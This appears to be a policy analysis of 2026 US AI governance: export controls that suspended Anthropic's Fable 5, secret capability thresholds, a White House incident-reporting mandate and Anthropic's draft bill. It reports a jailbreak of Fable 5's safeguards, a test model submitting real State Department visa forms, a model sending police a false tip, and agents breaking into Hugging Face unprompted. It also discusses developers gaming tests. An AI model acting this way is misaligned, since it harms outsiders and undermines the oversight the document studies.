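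Section 3 ends with a provision that it must not be read to authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. This limits what the section adds to the government's powers but does not remove older ones, a distinction that became important ten days later. Another clause preserves whatever authority agencies already have by law.

### Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a successor model. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had safeguards that blocked dangerous requests for help with hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted Glasswing partners.

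| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 June | The Commerce Department orders Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals; Anthropic suspends both models for everyone |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations; OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls on both Anthropic models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |
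| 8 July | The administration reportedly clears GPT-5.6 for broad release |

Press accounts differ on how long the suspension lasted. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported two weeks, while The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported roughly three. The controls lasted 18 days and most users were without Fable 5 for 19, based on the dates in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

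The legal basis was export control, not Executive Order 14409. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) calls the letter of 12 June an export control directive that cited national security authorities. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) attributes it to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the office that had collected test results under President Biden. The article also quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter of 30 June, in which he wrote that exports of the models, including "deemed exports", no longer needed a licence. A deemed export is giving access to a foreign national inside the country. Anthropic's posts do not name a regulation.

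This legal tool was poorly suited to the danger. The order covered foreign nationals anywhere, including those who worked at Anthropic, but would have let an American criminal keep access. It shut out everyone only because Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

The finding that led to the order came from Amazon researchers, who had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. In its own tests, Anthropic found that much weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that all eight models it tried could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, the finding showed no uplift over tools already on sale. Anthropic also reported that CAISI's researchers considered the safeguards "extraordinarily strong".

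All of this is Anthropic's account, and the government has published no comparable analysis. An unnamed senior official told Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*) that the company had been unwilling to address the concerns and had lost the administration's trust. According to Anthropic, the letter of 12 June gave no details of the concern, which would have made it hard to address at once.

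Under the illustrative tree, a finding with high harm and minor uplift has medium stakes. With preliminary evidence and a model open to the public, the outcome would be "notify". Even if officials believed the uplift was major, the outcome would be a full report and a second test before any restriction.

The government's decision is easier to defend under the cost formula. Suppose a needless suspension costs $100 million and a timely one prevents $5 billion of expected harm. Officials should then suspend the model if they think the chance that the finding is grave exceeds about 2%, and on 12 June they may well have thought so. But their estimate should have fallen sharply once testers showed that older models could do the same thing. On these figures, the first few days of the suspension are easier to justify than the remaining two weeks.

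Anthropic acknowledged that neither side could point to an agreed standard. It began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for rating "jailbreaks", methods of bypassing a model's safeguards. The draft has four criteria: how far the method takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it unlocks, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others can find it. Amazon's finding would presumably score low on the first two. Like SSVC, the scale covers separate features of a finding, but it combines them into a score, so its users will have to agree on how to weigh them.

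The controls ended after Anthropic promised officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and quick notice of significant jailbreaks. Anthropic also trained a new filter, which blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time but stops more harmless programming requests than before. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick as writing that the government had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", though the system has no licensing.

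OpenAI received a request instead of an order. It had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, a family of three models led by GPT-5.6 Sol. On 26 June it announced that, at the government's request, it was starting with a small group of trusted partners whose participation it had shared with officials. Bloomberg counted 20 partners with access through Amazon's cloud service, according to The Stack, a technology news site. Broad release was approved 12 days later.

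Both interventions came before 1 August, when the classified threshold was due. Officials may already have been using a draft of it, but neither company's public statements mention one. Both episodes therefore show how the government restricts models without an agreed mitigation threshold, and they cannot be used to judge the classified one.

### The framework nobody has published

According to Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026), the administration reportedly finalised the voluntary framework in early August and declined to release it. Conner was still waiting for the document in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as unresolved which models the framework covers, who may see the document, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

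The last of these matters for early warning. If the framework had applied in April and barred such sharing, the UK might not have been able to test Mythos Preview, which would have left the public without its best independent evidence about the model.

Conner mainly argues that the voluntary system has become licensing in practice. He says no single step amounts to licensing, but that a company that has watched the government switch off a competitor's product will treat the next request as an instruction. He also says the June suspension starkly contradicted the order's promise. Strictly, it did not, because the order left export controls alone, but that is little reassurance to a company deciding whether to refuse a request. If a developer refused a request and released its model without consequences, that would be good evidence against his argument.

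He also worries about favouritism, because no public rule prevents the White House from giving one political party's committee early access and denying it to the other's. But he accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model quickly, and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to provide a temporary power to do so, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Anthropic also supports a power to block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent process set out in law.

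### Should the threshold be secret?

Merve Hickok, a critic of the order, concedes in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026) that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and cannot detect. This is the best argument for secrecy, which also makes it harder for developers to game the tests. Because designation brings delay, a developer that knew the tests could train its model to do badly on them, or stop improving its score just below the threshold.

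But she points out that outsiders cannot know what the threshold is, how officials set it, or whether they apply it consistently. The order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes. Even the people who build a model may not learn how it scored if they lack security clearance. The order lets officials share assessments with developers "as appropriate", which could solve that problem for some companies, but not for the hospitals and banks that must prepare for the model's release.

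A secret threshold also makes it harder for developers to plan releases. A company that plans to launch a model in six weeks may need to set aside 30 days for the government, and further time for trusted partners, if the model is covered. Without knowing the threshold, a cautious company will submit every model, while one that would rather avoid the delay can decline to ask. Secrecy can therefore lead to both too many reports and too few, much as a vague threshold does. The parties also cannot use past findings to test whether they agree unless all of them have clearance.

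In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects to having the NSA director both write the standard and rule on whether it has been met, because nobody with the right expertise is then in a position to catch mistakes. She proposes that the Defense Department bring in independent assessors from federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure facilities and government contracts, and they do not depend on funding from the developers they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does.

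The published criteria would address much of Conner's worry about favouritism. The assessors would help less with independence than Liu suggests. They have no stake in a developer's success, but they rely on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, and may hesitate to tell it that its benchmark is wrong. They would also add time to a review that can last at most 30 days, and the public would still not see the results.

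The government could publish the threshold but keep the tests secret. The threshold might be completing a simulated network attack that would take an expert 20 hours, in at least 2 of 10 attempts, with 100 million tokens each. The simulated network itself would remain classified. Developers could build their own version to estimate whether their models met the threshold, and outsiders could debate whether 20 hours was the right figure. Adversaries would learn roughly what worries the government, but not which of their exploits it can detect. Developers could game the threshold to some extent, though the secret tests would catch part of this. The UK institute already publishes the length of its simulation, the number of attempts and the token budget.

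The administration seems instead to be moving toward less disclosure. Hickok cites news reports, published days after the order, that the administration had asked CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments.

### What a cyber threshold leaves out

Unlike Executive Order 14110, the new order has a threshold only for cyber capabilities. Mythos Preview's biological skill probably crossed Anthropic's CB-1 threshold, but a model with the same biological skill and weaker hacking skill could fall outside the order.

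Government might reasonably start with cyber, because software security already has established ways to act on a warning, from private disclosure to CISA's patching deadlines. In biology, if a model can help a novice make a dangerous virus, there is no manufacturer to notify and no patch to send out. The possible defenders are DNA suppliers, vaccine makers, hospitals and health agencies, and they have no standard way to receive a confidential finding about an AI model.

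The same facts also support the opposite conclusion. Anthropic could have taken its cyber findings directly to Apple, Microsoft and the maintainers of Linux without involving any agency. A developer with a biological finding has no equally obvious place to report it, so a government office that could take the report and find the right defenders would add more than it would in cyber. Vaccines also take much longer to prepare than most patches, which is a reason for earlier warning. Anthropic's June commitments, which cover "areas relevant to national security", could include biology, but they are voluntary and apply only to Anthropic.

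A cyber benchmark can also miss part of the danger from hacking, because it measures how well a model attacks a network when told to. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July without being told to attack it, so their skill was only part of the problem. Two models with the same score on the classified benchmark could differ greatly in how likely they are to attack a network without being told to.

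## The October 2026 reporting mandate and Anthropic's draft bill

In 2026 Anthropic told one of its test models to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice form failed to load, the model found the real one on a State Department website and submitted it. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) counts 20 incomplete visa applications submitted between May and August. After Anthropic disclosed them in October, the White House announced that AI companies must report such incidents, but it set no threshold. A week later, the press described a draft law from Anthropic that set a very high threshold.

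### What Anthropic disclosed

The State Department processed none of the applications. Anthropic discovered the problem in late September and told the department on 8 October, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). In July, another Anthropic model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic also noticed this in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay.

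Neither event killed or injured anyone, so California's incident rule would probably not have applied. The unpublished framework under Executive Order 14409 had no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents caused by unreleased models, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

### What the White House left out

The leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that President Trump had announced five days earlier, responded on 9 October. They wrote that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm, and that this was "not optional". Curi and colleagues report that the requirement covers all AI companies. The statement did not specify the requirement's legal basis, trigger, deadline or penalty.

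The statement cites no legal basis for the mandate. It calls reporting a "critical national security obligation" and mentions a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers, presumably the voluntary accord they had signed in September. Eight days later, the force's head, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, discussed the visa incident in a television interview. MeriTalk took his remarks to mean that the force was still considering mandatory reporting, which would be odd if companies already had a legal duty to report.

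Older laws cover some cases. CNA notes that public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), whose chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is one of the force's leaders, can pursue companies that mislead consumers about safety. But neither clearly applies to a company that delays reporting stray visa forms.

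The trigger for reporting, "incidents involving their models", could mean anything from a break-in at a bank to a chatbot's bad medical advice. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes the target as "rogue behavior", which is narrower but no more precise.

**Deadline.** A requirement to report "immediately" needs a defined starting point. Suppose a model sends a false tip on 10 July, staff notice it in the logs on 25 September, they finish investigating on 3 October, and the company calls the police on 6 October. The delay is 88 days counted from the event, 11 from discovery, or 3 from the end of the investigation. If the clock starts at discovery, a company that rarely checks its logs can report months after the event without breaking the rule, so a duty to report is effective only if there is also a duty to monitor.

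The force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate delayed notification, but they did not specify a penalty. Developers that expect no penalty have little reason to report their own embarrassing failures. Others, remembering that the government forced Claude Fable 5 offline in June, may report every oddity to stay on good terms with officials.

The second reaction could produce a lot of reading. Suppose each of six companies runs a million agent tasks a month, and in one of every 10,000 the agent does something outside its instructions. If the companies reported every case, the government would receive 600 reports a month. Screening them at two hours each would take about seven full-time staff, and fully reviewing them at 40 hours each would take about 144.

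### A definition, in voluntary guidance

The force held its first official meeting on 15 October and put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a reporting system. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the system should give government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, though the meeting reportedly did not discuss new laws or rules. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the force also adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period for answering questions about how government should handle AI. That period ends around 12 February 2027.

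The next day, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for handling incidents while companies train and test AI agents. According to Hoefer, they define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed, and these actions compromise the controls its operator set to limit the task or preserve human oversight. An event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, but not if the main cause is an adversary's manipulation of the model.

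This is much more precise than the statement of 9 October, although companies can still dispute what counts as "significant". The visa applications probably qualify. The method Amazon's researchers used to get past Fable 5's safeguards in June would not qualify, because people were directing the model. Michael's system is also supposed to cover jailbreaks, so the two efforts may complement each other.

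The practices also define a near-miss as an event that created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent" risk of a control incident without becoming one. Under the practices, companies can share both kinds of event with the three agencies, and should preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can alter undetected, and strengthen their controls before restarting a system. Such logs would help with the monitoring problem, but the practices are voluntary.

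A dangerous capability can go unreported under this definition. In the earlier example, an unreleased model took over a simulated power grid, but its testers had told it to and it crossed no boundary, so this was not a control incident. The force has asked the President's science advisers for a report on three kinds of risk, one of which includes "dual-use applications", so it may yet propose a threshold for capabilities.

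### The accord and its deadlines

Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House accord on 29 September. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, a Czech news report, lists four commitments: robust internal controls to monitor what models can do, internal teams for this work, cooperation with independent outside auditors, and an independent committee to oversee the teams. None of these commits the companies to reporting incidents to government, so the accord is a weak basis for the duty announced in October.

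On 3 December the companies and the force agreed on dates. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives them as follows:

- **By 31 December 2026**, each company forms its internal team, hires an external auditor, and announces a process for controls meant to stop models from getting into digital systems in unexpected ways.
- **By 31 January 2027**, minimum standards for those controls are in place, and a committee of each board aims to have met to review compliance.

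Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding agreement. The deadlines let outsiders see whether a company has hired an auditor, but they do not establish what an auditor should do after finding a dangerous capability, or whom to tell.

### From warnings to legal relief

By November the task force was putting more emphasis on incentives. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that on 12 November Michael described progress on national standards for developers' incident reports. Members also discussed how to get critical infrastructure operators to report attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences.

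Accounts differ on who would benefit from the liability relief. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying Bloomberg, reports that the task force urged agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, to encourage AI companies to report serious ones. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for companies whose defences have been overwhelmed by an AI-driven attack. Geller's version fits better with CNA's account. It is also easier to defend, because a hospital that had reasonable protections is a victim, whereas a developer whose agent broke into the hospital is closer to the cause.

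Developers may still need some legal protection if the government wants candid reports. Hoefer points out that a report explaining what failed and when engineers knew helps prevent the next incident, but is just as useful to someone suing the company. The force could protect only developers that report within, say, 72 hours of discovery. Unconditional protection would remove a reason to prevent incidents and give the government nothing in return. With or without such a condition, developers have to know what counts as a reportable incident before they can rely on the protection.

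### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a draft bill. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the bill would let the government block a model only if the danger was foreseeable, imminent, and great enough to kill or severely injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon, or a model evading its developer's control.

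The figures match those in California's law, but this list is narrower. California also counts chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, which press accounts of the draft do not mention. A model that could help make nerve agents but had no other dangerous capability might therefore fall outside the federal power to block models, no matter how many people it could help kill.

The draft would work in four steps:

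1. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department periodically assess each developer and its models. The developer may pay them if the payment does not depend on the outcome.
2. If they find an "imminent enumerated risk", they must tell the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment, a detail from CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.
3. The department can ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model. It cannot suspend the model itself.
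4. The judge decides. No other federal department, agency or officer may halt the model's development, deployment or internal use.

Developers would also have to publish safety frameworks and reports on new models, protect whistleblowers, and report critical safety incidents to the department. The June framework on which Anthropic based the bill covers only companies that train very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or annual AI research spending above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The law firm still described the bill as an early, private draft on 5 November.

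### A danger that is foreseeable but not imminent

California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that is "foreseeable and material". Anthropic's draft reportedly borrows much of that law's language, but its phrase "imminent enumerated risk" adds a further test. A foreseeable risk is one that a competent person could predict, a material risk is large enough to matter, and an imminent risk is about to cause harm. The phrase suggests that the draft lists the risks that count and requires notice only when one of them is imminent.

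Suppose an outside evaluator starts testing the power-grid model on 1 March, and the model takes over the simulated grid on 8 March. A second test gives the same result. The evaluator completes the assessment on 12 April. A real attack in winter could kill more than 1,000 people, and the model would carry out most of it, so the risk is foreseeable and material. But only the developer's staff can use the model, the weights are well protected, and the evaluator expects a rival to catch up around 8 July.

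On 12 April the evaluator could reasonably conclude that the danger is not imminent. The draft would then not require the 72-hour notice, and the Commerce Department would have no grounds to ask for a suspension. Grid operators might not learn of the danger until the developer publishes its report on the model at release. If "foreseeable and material" were enough to require notice, the department would know by 15 April, 12 weeks before the rival catches up.

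Even then, the 8 March result would be 38 days old, because the 72 hours start when the evaluator completes the assessment. Starting the 72 hours when an evaluator confirms an alarming result would remove most of that delay. It would also stop a developer from delaying a report by asking for a longer assessment.

"Imminent" is also ambiguous about probability. If a model on sale to the public gives criminals a 1% chance of carrying out a catastrophic attack within a year, one evaluator might call the danger imminent because an attack could come tomorrow, while another might not because an attack is unlikely. A threshold that specified a number of months and a minimum probability would be easier to apply, though evaluators would still have to guess at when an attack might come and how likely it is.

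### One line for notice and suspension?

If "imminent" applies to both steps, the draft sets the same threshold for telling government about a danger and for suspending a model, even though the costs of a mistake are very different. Suppose 50 findings each have a 1% chance of being grave, and the figures are the same as in the earlier examples. A needless notice costs $8,000, while notice of a grave finding prevents $10 million in harm. A needless suspension costs $100 million, while a suspension over a grave finding prevents $5 billion in harm.

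| | Cost of false alarms | Harm prevented | Worth doing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify government of all 50 | $0.4 million | $5 million | Yes |
| Suspend all 50 models | $4,950 million | $2,500 million | No |

With these figures, the threshold is again about 0.08% for notice and about 2% for suspension. A single threshold of 2% would mean that government received none of the 50 findings, while a single threshold of 0.08% would mean suspending 50 models when the expected number of grave dangers among them is 0.5. The figures are invented, but the two thresholds would be equal only if a needless notice were as burdensome, relative to the harm it might prevent, as a needless suspension.

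A needless suspension also prevents defensive work. After the June order against Anthropic, dozens of prominent security leaders warned that the government might be weakening American cyber defences, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They feared other companies would stop building tools that find and fix software flaws. These concerns support a high threshold for suspension and the draft's requirement for a judge's approval, but not a high threshold for notice.

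Developers might object that a notice exposes them to pressure. An official who learns of a worrying result can ask the company to wait, and after June few companies would feel free to refuse. A high threshold for notice protects them from that pressure. But the draft already protects them in another way, by leaving suspension to a judge and barring other federal agencies from ordering one. Those limits make a notice harder for officials to misuse, so there is less reason to restrict notices to imminent dangers.

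The number of notices would also be manageable. If evaluators assessed six developers four times a year and every assessment produced a notice, the Commerce Department would receive 24 a year. Reviewing them at 40 hours each would take 960 hours, about half of one person's working year. So few evaluators could not produce nearly as many reports as banks do unless they sent every test result separately.

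The draft bill might have changed the outcome in June, but this is less certain than its wording suggests. A judge would probably have wanted to know why Fable 5 was dangerous if older models could find the same flaws. But the government's letter formally cut off access only for foreign nationals, so a ban on "suspending" models might not stop officials from sending the same letter again.

### Other bills and what they would catch

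Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the *FRONTIER Act*, CNA reports. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced that bill in the US House in July 2026 and sponsored it with Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would let the Commerce Department suspend or restrict a model after making a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk", according to CFO Dive.

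Both proposals therefore reserve suspension for imminent dangers and differ mainly in who decides. The department could act faster without a judge, which helps if a model is already attacking hospitals. But it could also suspend a model by mistake, and the company might lose weeks of sales before a court corrected the error. Congress could combine the two by letting the department suspend a model for, say, seven days while a judge reviews the department's written finding.

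An Anthropic spokesperson called the draft's proposals "sensible policies", according to *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, a Bloomberg report in The Business Times. Anthropic has an interest in making suspension difficult, since two of its models were suspended in June. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* notes that the draft's thresholds are high and that a company the law would regulate wrote them. That is a reason to check the thresholds carefully, but a judge's review would also protect Anthropic's competitors and customers.

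In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have drafted their own bill on catastrophic risks. CNA's September article also describes federal legislation that would make companies report dangerous behaviour, such as a model's attempts to evade human oversight, before it causes harm. CNA does not name the bill or its sponsor. The bill may not be the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. That act also addresses loss of control and "scheming behavior", but it is mainly about testing. It would require developers to submit models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to the Department of Energy for tests before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

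A duty to report evasion has a much lower threshold than Anthropic's draft, because it requires neither mass casualties nor imminent danger. It would still depend on what the model does without permission rather than on what it can do. The table applies four of these triggers to two real cases and the hypothetical power-grid result. Some answers are judgements, because Congress has passed neither bill and no court has interpreted the October statement.

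| | White House statement | Voluntary federal practices | Evaluator's notice in Anthropic's draft | Duty to report evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa applications | Yes | Probably | No | Unclear |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Probably |
| Power-grid test result | Unclear | No | Only if "imminent" | No |

The triggers based on misbehaviour apply more readily to the visa applications than to the power-grid result, although the power-grid model could kill far more people. This is partly because lawmakers and officials were reacting to the summer's incidents, in which models acted without permission. A rule for reporting capabilities would need its own trigger, such as a specified result on a particular test.

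### Replacing state rules

Anthropic's draft bill would override state and local rules on public disclosure of risks, outside audits and critical incident reports. Developers would have one set of forms and one deadline. Companies and Congress would have to get the federal threshold right, because states could no longer cover what it missed.

The states' thresholds also have gaps. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI governance think tank GovAI, reports that California officials decided the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the European authorities.

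California may soon lower its threshold. On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations to expand incident reporting, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). A federal law like Anthropic's draft would block at least the wider reporting. According to press accounts, the draft's ban on suspending models applies to federal bodies, so California might keep the power to shut a model down but lose the incident reports it would use to decide when to do so.

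In June, Anthropic said Congress should not override state law without a federal law "at least as strong" as the company's framework, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. This condition compares a federal law with Anthropic's own proposal rather than with the state laws it would replace. A federal law could therefore meet the condition but be weaker than state law for smaller developers. California requires these developers to report incidents, but they would have no federal duty to do so if the bill keeps the June framework's size limits. If the override also covered them, neither state nor federal law would require them to report incidents.
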